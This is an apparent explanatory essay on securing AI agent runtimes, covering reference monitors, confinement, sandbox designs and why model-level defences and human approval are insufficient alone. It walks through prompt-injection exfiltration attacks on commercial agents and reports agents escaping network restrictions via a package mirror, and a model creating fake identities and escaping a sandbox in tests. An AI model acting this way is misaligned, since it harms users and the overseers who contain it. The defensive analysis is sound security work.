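# The agent runtime environment as a security boundary

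## What is an agent's runtime environment, and what would make it a security boundary?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. A tool may run a command on a computer, fetch a web page, edit a file or send a message. Since the model only produces text, ordinary software has to carry out each call and return the result. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus the "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. An agent's runtime environment, or runtime, is everything it runs in and acts through: the scaffolding software, the place where its code executes, its network connections, the passwords and tokens it can use, its stored memory, the other agents it works with, the services behind them and the logs.

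Companies now give agents access they used to reserve for staff. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company routinely gives its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Each such grant increases the agent's blast radius, the engineering term for the most damage that the failure of one component could cause.

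Developers can try to keep an agent within limits by training the model well, having a person approve its actions, or making the surrounding system enforce the limits so that a bad output from the model does no harm. The system needs a security boundary to enforce those limits. This is an interface where some mechanism checks requests from untrusted parts before they can take effect. A sandbox for running code could serve as this boundary. The whole runtime could too, but that is more ambitious because it has many more parts and many more ways out.

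### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that crashes whenever a date field is empty. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles such a request. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the developer's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, possibly after hundreds of rounds.

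The agent starts by reading the repository's source files, README and bug report, which all enter the same prompt as the developer's request. Anyone who can edit one of those files can therefore add text to the prompt, and if the model wrongly follows that text as an instruction, the result is a prompt injection. Many runtimes also give agents a memory that persists between sessions, so text read today can still affect a task next month.

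The fix needs a date-handling package, so the agent installs one, which requires a network path and involves running strangers' code. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident describes a research environment in which each run had its own container, a lightweight isolated environment, and the network was designed to be controlled from outside that container. Containers fetched packages from an internal mirror, a server that stands between them and the public package registries. This is a form of egress control, which limits where traffic leaving the confined area may go and what it may carry. A package mirror belongs to the runtime because the agent acts through it, even though few people would think of it as part of an agent.

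The tests run next, executing the repository's code, the new package's code and whatever the agent has just written. They run in a sandbox, which limits their access to files, the network and other processes. The sandbox may be a container that shares the host's operating-system kernel, or a microVM, a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel.

While the tests run, the agent starts a helper agent to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. The orchestrator is the component that starts agents, divides work among them and passes their messages. Delegation means giving the helper a task and some authority to do it. The helper returns its findings as text, which becomes part of the first agent's prompt.

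Finally, the agent needs a credential to push a branch to the company's code host. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which set-up code adds the repository's access token to the local copy of the repository, so the agent can push from inside the sandbox without handling the token. Tokens for other tools stay in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy fetches them when a call needs them. The service writes each event to a session log that is separate from both the harness and the sandbox.

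### The classical theory

People worried about running untrusted programs on important computers long before agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the report of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders out, but the panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs. An agent inside its runtime is in a similar position.

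Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, some data or a device, and allows or refuses it according to a policy that explicitly states which actions and data flows are permitted. Anderson drew the policy as a matrix, with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the allowed operations in the cells. A coding agent's row might contain "read, write" under the working directory, "create branch" under the code host, and nothing under the production database.

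Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody could know that the first two conditions hold. The second condition has an important consequence for agents. If the check does not apply to some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same conditions. The modern name for that apparatus is the trusted computing base (TCB), the parts that must work correctly for the security claim to hold.

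The Honeywell 635, a commercial system of the day running the GCOS III operating system, failed the test. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, but to read a file the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended. The operating system could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because with its supporting software it ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. Almost the same argument applies to the package mirror, which connects to the outside for the agent without the restrictions that the sandbox places on the agent's own connections.

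*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) offers eight design principles, on the grounds that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Least privilege gives each program only the access its job needs, which limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to audit. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown, and depends on a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Fail-safe defaults mean refusing whatever the policy does not explicitly permit. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed.

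Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply to the coding agent. Economy of mechanism means keeping protection code small and simple, because normal use never exercises unwanted access paths and only close inspection will find them. Least common mechanism means minimising what users share, because anything shared is a potential information path between them. A package mirror that serves every agent in a company is one such shared mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder called these principles warnings, not absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine the design more closely.

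Access control still doesn't stop a program from leaking data it is allowed to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this problem. A customer runs a borrowed program and gives it only the data it needs, but the program could pass that data to the program's owner. In the bug-fix example, the developer is the customer, the agent is the borrowed program, and the outsider who planted text in the README takes the place of the program's owner.

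Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files or other state that the confined program can write and someone else can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for the service, in which Lampson noted a program could encode a few bits. Covert channels are those not meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how fast the machine runs for everyone else. The coding agent has a storage channel in the mirror's shared storage, a legitimate channel in the text of the branch it pushes, and a covert channel in the timing of its requests.

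The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. His workable version is a transitivity rule, which requires any untrusted program that a confined program calls to be confined too. The rule covers the helper agent, any tool server and the mirror. Lampson also required a confined program to keep nothing between calls, a requirement that an agent with persistent memory violates. He doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and suggested that a customer willing to tolerate some leakage could settle for limiting a covert channel's capacity.

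### Four places to draw the boundary

Engineers have a choice about where to put the check. The table sets out four options for the bug-fix example.

| Boundary | What must work correctly | What may misbehave | Route still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's response to every text it reads | Files, web pages, tool results | A planted line in the README leads the model to send a key out |
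| The single tool call | The gate and the tools behind it | The model | "Run the tests" is one permitted call, whatever the test files contain |
| The code sandbox | The isolation layer, the host and every service within reach | All code inside the sandbox | The package mirror, and tools that run outside the sandbox |
| The whole runtime | The isolation layer, the host, the policy and the monitor at every exit | The model, its tools, its memory and its helpers | Harm that the policy permits; covert channels |

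Placing the security boundary at the model makes the model part of the trusted computing base (TCB). Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1% to search for. Determined attackers have so far kept finding the cases where such monitors fail.

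A check on each tool call is independent of the model only if the agent cannot bypass or alter it. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) examines checks on calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Many existing checks are libraries loaded into the agent's process. Code in that process can skip the library, overwrite its checking function, or change a refusal into an approval before anything acts on it, without exploiting a bug. Son therefore moved the check into the kernel of an experimental operating system, where the agent's code cannot address it.

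That deals with tampering, but it does less about tool calls whose names and arguments look harmless and don't reveal their effects. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code. The product asked for human approval before many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it allowed `ping` without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and pass them to `ping` as part of an address, and looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. A sequence of calls can also be harmful even if each call is fine on its own. For example, reading a password file and then posting to a website can leak the passwords.

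A sandbox's advantage is that it confines processes no matter what started them. *SideKernel* (2026) gives the agent full privileges inside the sandbox and treats the reason for any hostility as irrelevant. It distinguishes a "south" boundary, which protects the host's files and processes, from a "north" boundary, which faces the network and is meant to stop data and attacks from going out. Neither is much use alone, because an agent with open network access could send out the developer's login keys, and an agent with open file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access, as Anthropic explains for Claude Code's sandbox.

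Products differ in what they put inside the sandbox. According to Bolin, Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. If the coding agent looks up the bug report through such a server, the lookup happens outside Codex's sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) concludes more generally that protection is incomplete once the confined code can reach an unsandboxed helper tool or an unfiltered channel.

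In the July 2026 incident, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around their network restrictions through a shared package mirror and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces this to incomplete mediation, since the mirror could make outbound requests that the agents could not make themselves. The mirror had become a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. Its writable storage also let supposedly isolated runs communicate with each other, which is an example of Lampson's storage channel.

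Extending the boundary to the whole runtime is a response to this kind of failure. *Kairos* (2026) puts the model, its tools, its memory and every process it spawns inside one isolation boundary, and sends all outside effects through a small, fixed set of file, network and control channels. A monitor on those channels can check an effect without identifying whether a tool call or a script produced it. Three guarantees hold for any agent behaviour: every effect that leaves passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees assume that effects can leave only through the monitored channels, which was not true in the OpenAI case.

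There is less agreement on whether the harness belongs in the TCB. *AgentKernel* (2026) places the model, the application code and the orchestration software outside the TCB and treats them as things to contain. *AGATE* (2026) trusts only selected mechanisms in and around the harness, but warns that declaring the rest outside the TCB does not stop the system from depending on it. If a check depends on the harness intercepting tool calls, or if the harness has to deliver a person's approval unaltered, those functions are in the TCB even if the design excludes them.

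The list of trusted parts can be long. For *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that sits on top of an ordinary operating system, it includes the runtime's own managers, the providers that connect it to resources, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, and the human operator when approving something. This makes Anderson's third condition harder to meet, because a wider boundary closes more routes but usually increases the amount of code that has to be correct. Son's kernel alone is about 194,000 lines, which invites the objection Anderson made to GCOS III. The best available answer is probably the proposal in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* to build the monitor as several small, purpose-built enforcement points, such as an egress proxy and a tool gateway, that together cover every security-relevant action. Each is then small enough to inspect, but establishing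 that together they cover every such action is a separate and harder problem.

### What the claim says

The security claim for a runtime is that no effect prohibited by a given policy occurs, whatever the model outputs. This claim assumes that the TCB works correctly and that every path from an untrusted part to a protected resource passes through the reference monitor.

"Whatever the model outputs" covers a model that follows a planted instruction, one that makes an honest mistake and one that has aims of its own. The claim includes no estimate of how likely any of these is. It still holds if the agent attempts something forbidden, such as opening a connection, and the monitor blocks it. The argument also remains valid if a stronger model replaces the current one, but a stronger model may be better at finding bugs in the TCB, which would make the first premise harder to maintain.

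The second premise is hard to establish even for a careful builder. Saltzer and Schroeder described security as a negative requirement because one has to show that nothing unauthorised can happen, which means anticipating every possible threat. Son's paper is a recent example. Its first version reported 123 paths from agent to system, all of them mediated. After rebuilding the test, Son counted 59 paths and found six system calls that reached resources without going through the gate.

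The claim also doesn't require the agent to get anything done, so a runtime that refuses every request satisfies it. Lampson similarly noted that confining a program does not guarantee that it will still work.

The claim also doesn't show that the policy is the right one. Suppose the policy lets the coding agent push any new branch, and each push starts an automated build that holds the company's deployment keys. Code in the agent's branch can then run with access to those keys. The monitor would have checked every request and correctly allowed each one, but the keys would still be exposed because the person who wrote the policy did not think of the build system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats matching a policy to what users and administrators intend as an open research problem. People can at least examine and correct an explicit policy. As long as its meaning and enforcement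 stay fixed, narrowing the set of permitted actions can't allow anything the policy used to exclude.

### What a runtime would have to provide

Most of what a builder needs follows from the two premises and the policy. If the TCB is to work correctly while hostile code runs next to it, and every path is to be mediated, the runtime needs the following:

- Isolation. Neither the test code nor the installed package may alter the monitor, the host or another agent's sandbox.
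- Mediated network access, which has to extend to what the mirror and similar services can do for the agent, since checking only the first connection leaves the rest of the path open.
- Credentials out of the agent's reach. A token that someone has copied out of the sandbox works from any machine, on paths where no monitor stands.
- Bounded delegation. By Lampson's transitivity rule, confinement has to extend to the helper, and the helper should not end up with more authority than the agent that started it.

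The policy adds two requirements, one of which is task-specific permission. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in the code host GitLab saying that the work is finished. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should have different permissions, but by then it has read text that outsiders may have written.

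The other is control of data flow. Permission to read a file and permission to push a branch are separate yes-or-no decisions, and an agent granted both can copy the file into the branch. If the crash came from a real customer's record, the agent may have to read that record but must keep it out of the code. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data by source or sensitivity and restricting where labelled data may go.

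Two further requirements exist because the premises may be false. The first is a trustworthy record. Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves no sign, and Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a clever attacker can undo the logical traces of a break-in, including stored records of tampering. A log the agent can reach is therefore weak evidence. Even an intact log can leave an attribution gap, in which an action was properly authenticated but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. For example, the code host may record a valid token and a new branch but not which agent made the push or who asked for it.

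The second is a reliable stop. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder asked what should happen if an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may expose the data, and cutting the user off immediately may ruin legitimate work. They also warned that a system that stores the results of earlier authority checks must update them when the authority changes. With agents there is more to withdraw, because killing the coding agent's process may leave its helper running, its token valid and its branch on the server.

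## Why not rely on a well-behaved model or a person's approval?

A runtime that met all of these requirements would take a lot of work to build. A developer could more easily use a model that almost never does anything harmful, or have a person approve each risky step. Either one works most of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how often it fails and whether an attacker can choose when it fails.

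### The case for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues at length for treating the model as untrusted. This means that the security claim assumes nothing about how the model behaves, not that the model is malicious. The paper accepts that a robust, benign model reduces the burden on other defences, and objects only to designs in which security depends on the model alone.

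One reason not to rely on a well-behaved model is that defences against adversarial attacks have a poor record. For years researchers tried to build image classifiers that would resist adversarial inputs, which are pictures altered so that the classifier gets them wrong, and attackers kept breaking the defences. Attackers have since done the same to language models with little more effort. These failures don't prove that the next defence will fail too, and the paper presents its view that persistent attackers will always get through only as a conjecture.

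Language models are also structurally vulnerable to malicious instructions because they receive everything in the prompt as one stream of text. They have no equivalent to an operating system's ability to mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which stops the processor from running an attacker's data as code. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions inside them, but this only makes the model more likely to ignore them, and attackers have found ways around it. Developers also cannot forbid the model to follow any instructions it reads, because an agent that looks up how to use an unfamiliar programming interface has to follow the documentation. The model therefore has to judge which instructions to follow in each text.

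The paper describes two weaknesses in leaving authorisation to the model's judgement: intent ambiguity and non-deterministic fragility. Intent ambiguity arises because ordinary language is vague. If a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up the old branches", the agent may take that to include a colleague's unfinished work. With no policy outside the model, the agent has permission to act on whatever interpretation it reaches. Non-deterministic fragility arises because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a safe action in one run and a harmful one in the next. Turning the randomness off doesn't help much against an attacker, who can search for a change to the input that produces the harmful action every time.

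A second model that checks the first one's actions can catch many bad ones, but it makes a poor reference monitor. Nobody has formally specified which actions it should allow after which histories, so it can't be verified. It may also read text that the attacker wrote, and attackers can develop separate tricks for the model and its guard and use them together. Christodorescu and colleagues compare relying on such a guard to building memory protection on a processor that enforces the rule only some of the time.

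A security mechanism can have some chance of failing and still be sound. Anyone could in principle guess a cryptographic key, but cryptographers can bound the chance of that, given an assumption about how hard some mathematical problem is. For a model, the nearest thing to a bound is a failure rate measured on a set of test attacks, and a real attacker can use different ones.

### Eleven attacks on real agents

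As evidence, the paper examines eleven attacks on commercial products and tools and identifies which security principles each one violated. Three are familiar from the classical theory: least privilege, complete mediation, and tamper resistance for the trusted computing base (TCB). "Secure information flow" means that sensitive data must not reach untrusted places. "Human weak link" means a design has to account for people who misread a prompt or misconfigure a policy. All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, so the table lists only violations of the other principles, including three that the paper names in its discussion but leaves out of its own summary table.

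| Target | What the attacker achieved | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data, hidden in a link that the user then clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (exposed ports) | The agent's whole file system on a public web address | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT's memory | A copy of every later conversation | Tamper resistance, least privilege |
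| Amp | Arbitrary commands, after the agent edited its own settings | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | The user's login token, and with it the account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools ("Terminal DiLLMa") | Control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details from a site where the user had logged in | Human weak link |
| Devin (secret leaks) | Stored passwords and keys | Least privilege |
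| Cursor | Secrets from the code repository and the user's machine | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
| Claude Code | Keys, sent out through address look-ups | Least privilege |
| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix") | A command that the agent pasted into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

The score of eleven out of eleven for information flow is unsurprising, since almost any theft of data violates that principle by definition. The list includes only successful attacks, so it cannot show how often such attacks fail. Ten of them come from one security blog, Embrace The Red, with which one of the paper's authors is affiliated. The attacks do show that well-known products had these weaknesses and that some of the remedies are ordinary. Amp's developers, for example, could have made the settings file read-only for the agent. Other remedies are only partial,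 because nobody can list every safe web address for Copilot, and the right open ports for Devin depend on the task.

The ChatGPT case shows how long the effects of a single lapse can last. ChatGPT's memory feature stores information about the user for later conversations. The Mac app read a document or website containing hidden instructions that made it save a false memory. From then on, the memory caused the app to include an invisible image in its replies. To display an image, the app has to request it from a server, and the address it requested contained the user's words. The attacker ran that server and could read whatever the user typed afterward.

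A rule outside the model could have broken this chain at several points. It could have kept text from outside sources out of the memory, which the app presumably treated as a trusted record of the user's preferences. It could also have stopped the app from contacting servers the user's request didn't require, or from putting conversation text into the address of an outgoing request. These rules work without detecting the hidden instruction, whereas a defence inside the model has to detect it. Because the memory persists, a single miss exposes every later conversation.

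### What a person's approval can catch

The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had already switched off confirmation prompts, either for the ticket system involved or altogether. People switch them off because they are tiresome. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) says this led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention after approving many prompts. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of the prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%.

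Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of it. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that users are careless. The important measure is the share of bad actions that users refuse, which the approval rate doesn't show. In Anthropic's usage data, which is a little more informative, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch for signs that the agent has gone off course instead of checking each step. This takes skill and attention, and it gets harder as the agent's commands grow more complex or as several agents work at once. Anthropic did not expect users of Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, to judge shell commands at all.

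An approval prompt also can't protect against anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. In the simplest, Claude Code read a project's settings file at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and that file could include commands to run. An attacker who put such a file in a repository could run code on the machine of any developer who opened the project. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

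In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tried to fool the user instead of the model. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it, as a colleague might. Most of the prompt was routine set-up, but one step told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 runs of that prompt, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

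The 25 trials all used the same prompt, so they show that this attack was reliable but give little evidence of how many such attacks would succeed. The attack exploited a general weakness, though. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user wants, and here the user appeared to have asked for the theft. Asking for approval wouldn't have helped much either, because the request would have gone to the person who had just pasted in the prompt. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same instructions, and concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

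### How often model-level defences fail

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews tool calls in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and missed about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted.

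Missing 17% may sound tolerable for a single action, but a long task can involve many. Suppose an agent attempts ten overeager actions and the reviewer's misses are independent of one another. The chance that it catches all ten is 0.83^10, or about 16%, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83^10 ≈ 84%.

Independence is doubtful, because the reviewer probably has blind spots. In the extreme case, it always misses certain kinds of action and always catches the rest. Ten actions of the same kind then either all get through or are all caught, so the chance that at least one gets through is only 17%. But the average number of misses is still 1.7, the same as with independent reviews, because each failure lets all ten actions through. If an agent or an attacker learns from each refusal, later attempts have a better than 17% chance, and the chance that at least one gets through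 can exceed 84%.

Prompt injection tests offer some evidence about which effect is larger. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for that model, released in November 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Had the attempts been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports about 0.1% on single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones, compared with 9.5% if they were independent. So attempts overlap, even when the attacker adapts, but 100 attempts still raised the attacker's chances against Opus 4.7 more than fiftyfold.

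Prompt injection success rates have kept falling. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios tested, and that the success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 ranks that model as the company's most robust yet on an external test of injections that arrive through outside content.

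A low attack success rate in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, an attacker who made 200 attempts had a 57.1% chance of success with safeguards on and a 78.6% chance with them off. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate when attacks came directly through chat and a higher one when they came through tools and external content. Attacks usually reach an agent through tools and external content.

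The choice of attacker matters at least as much. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, no injections succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode across 72 scenarios run ten times each. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported success rates of 60–80% for a targeted attack on a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the first estimates how often a fixed set of attacks works, while the second estimates how well an attacker does when free to keep looking for one that works.

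### What the model layer does well

Model-level defences are still worthwhile. The strongest evidence for them comes from OpenAI's investigation of the July 2026 incident. The agents had run without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, so the company built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could cut such attempts to under 1% of the baseline. A second model that reviews tool calls would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI re-examined.

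Few security measures achieve a hundredfold reduction, but the number of attempts left depends on the baseline. If the baseline were one run in two, a hundredfold cut would still leave about 50 attempts in 10,000 runs. Re-examining old runs also can't show how the agents would have reacted to a refusal. OpenAI later tested that reaction by starting a model immediately after the reviewer had blocked one of its actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, never tried to get round the reviewer. In another test, which used very hard or impossible tasks with tempting off-limits targets nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

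OpenAI deploys Astra with monitoring as a second layer, and a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. One reason for caution is that Astra attempted simulated attacks on the people who maintain open-source software, and created fake identities, in independent evaluations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the same system card describes these evaluations.

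Models can also judge things that a fixed rule can't. "Do not share sensitive data" is a sensible policy, but what counts as sensitive depends on context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that formal policy languages can't express it. Similarly, a rule can block the deletion of a particular folder, but a model can judge whether a folder holds temporary files or the only copy of somebody's thesis.

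Many people run agents on their own computers with no boundary between the agent and their files and accounts. A sandbox would be safer, but Anthropic calls sandboxing high-maintenance because the user has to configure each new capability. Auto mode exists largely for these cases. Its reviewer stops 83% of overeager actions, which is much better than turning off permission prompts and letting the agent act without review, as many users would otherwise do.

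A more serious objection is that boundaries fail too, and may fail more often as models improve. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the host machine. An agent with that ability is much safer if it doesn't try to break out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that known failures, including the one in July, came from gaps in applying established principles and don't show that containment is hopeless. This seems right about past failures but is weaker as a prediction, because the paper also says that building and validating a complete boundary is difficult, especially around large, general-purpose services.

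### What each defence can promise

Neither a well-trained model nor an approval prompt can guarantee that a given harm won't happen. A model's developer can report a failure rate, which may be very low, but it applies only to the version, settings and kinds of attack that were tested. An approval prompt ensures only that somebody had the chance to refuse, which helps most when prompts are rare and the person understands them.

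Enforcement outside the model can guarantee that forbidden actions are blocked if the trusted computing base (TCB) works, the monitor covers every path and the policy is right. If a credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there, whether the request comes from an attacker, a confused model or an employee acting on a malicious email. The guarantee covers only what someone thought to forbid. An agent with permission to edit code can still write bad code, and the developer depends on the model and on whoever reviews its work to prevent or catch that.

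Using a well-behaved model and a boundary together is safer than using either alone. The chance of harm is the chance that the agent attempts something forbidden, multiplied by the chance that the boundary fails to stop it. If the agent makes an attempt in one of every 1,000 runs and the boundary fails to stop one attempt in 100, one run in 100,000 is harmful. The boundary's failure rate has to reflect runs in which the agent is trying to get past it, when a capable agent may be searching hard for a gap. A builder therefore learns little about that rate by watching a well-behaved agent and has to test the boundary with one that is trying to get out.

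## How should the code an agent runs be isolated?

Nobody has reviewed most of the code that a coding agent runs, so the builder has to assume that some of it is hostile and isolate all of it.

Isolation methods differ mostly in how much of the host's kernel the code can reach. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. To open a file or a network connection, a program must use a system call, which is a request to the kernel. If the kernel code that handles a call has a bug, a hostile program may be able to use it to take over the machine.

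### What each method leaves shared with the host

An operating-system sandbox runs the program on the host's kernel and limits what the program can request from it. macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. On Linux, the tool bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the file system, and a system-call filter determines which calls the kernel refuses.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox built for agents. It starts a child process, which first gives up access to any files and network ports that the policy doesn't list. The child then installs a filter against dangerous system calls before loading the agent's command, which inherits these limits and can't lift them. Some decisions, such as whether the command may connect to a particular server, have to wait until it is running. The filter passes the system calls that need these decisions to a supervisor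 process outside the sandbox. For a connection, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it only approved the address and let the original call continue, the program could change the address before the kernel read it again.

A container gives a group of processes its own files, process list and network interfaces, and usually a cap on memory. The files come from an image, a packaged set of programs and libraries. From the inside, a container looks like a separate computer, but its processes' system calls go straight to the host's kernel, which all containers on the machine share. One exploitable bug in that kernel can therefore endanger all of them.

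gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a substitute kernel in between. This is an ordinary program, called the Sentry, which intercepts the container's system calls and carries out most of them itself. The Sentry needs the host's kernel for some of the work, but its own filter permits only 84 kinds of call, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*. A hostile program would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find a host bug that it could reach through those 84 calls.

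A microVM runs the code on a real kernel of its own, the guest kernel, and uses the processor's virtualisation features to separate the guest's memory from the host's. The code's system calls go to the guest kernel, so an attacker who exploits a bug there controls the virtual machine but not the host. To escape, the attacker needs a bug in the processor, in the host kernel's support for virtualisation, or in the virtual machine monitor, a host program that imitates a disk and a few other devices for the guest. Firecracker, the monitor that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to run its customers' code, limits itself to 55 kinds of system call.

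Hardware-attested enclaves address the risk that the people running the host may be untrustworthy. *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) describes a service that AWS launched in November 2026. Its ordinary mode puts each container in its own microVM, and its confidential mode also keeps out the machine's administrators. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, produces a cryptographic proof of which code the enclave is running, and AWS's key service releases the decryption keys only if the proof matches what the customer expects. This is of limited help to an agent's owner, because the proof can show that the harness is genuine but doesn't cover the new code that the agent then writes and runs, which nobody could have listed in advance.

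### How much of the host each method exposes

Containers provide weaker isolation than microVMs, but other comparisons are harder. *SideKernel* leaves open whether Seatbelt is stronger or weaker than a microVM, because Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but also enforces its policy from inside that kernel. Which one is stronger depends on what the attacker can do.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five sandbox products on one Linux server with their default settings. The table gives four of their measures. The second column shows how many different host system calls each product's isolation software made while the sandbox loaded two large Python packages. The third shows how many of 14 system features linked to past exploits the sandboxed code could reach.

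| Product and isolation engine | Kinds of host call made | Exploit-linked features reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (28 checks) | Escape-class flaws published, May 2024–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor microVM) | 8 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| E2B (Firecracker microVM) | 13 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| microsandbox (libkrun microVM) | 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor (user-space kernel) | 41 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
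| Daytona (runc container) | 62 | 11 | 10 | 4 |

The ranking depends on the measure. The three microVMs make the fewest kinds of host call, while gVisor exposes the fewest exploit-linked features. Part of the difference arises because many of the features the third column counts for a microVM belong to the guest's own kernel, and exploiting one of those does not necessarily give access to the host. Arrakis ranks last in this column partly because it also lets guest code use a virtualisation device, which enlarges the attack surface without benefiting most agents.

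The last column needs similar care. "Escape-class" includes flaws that could lead to an escape but have no complete published attack, such as Cloud Hypervisor's one and one of Firecracker's two. Libkrun's zero is weak evidence of safety because its developers have published no automated bug-hunting and fewer users are looking for bugs in it. Daytona runs its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual system-call filter, so a carefully configured container would do better than Daytona's row suggests.

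### What isolation costs

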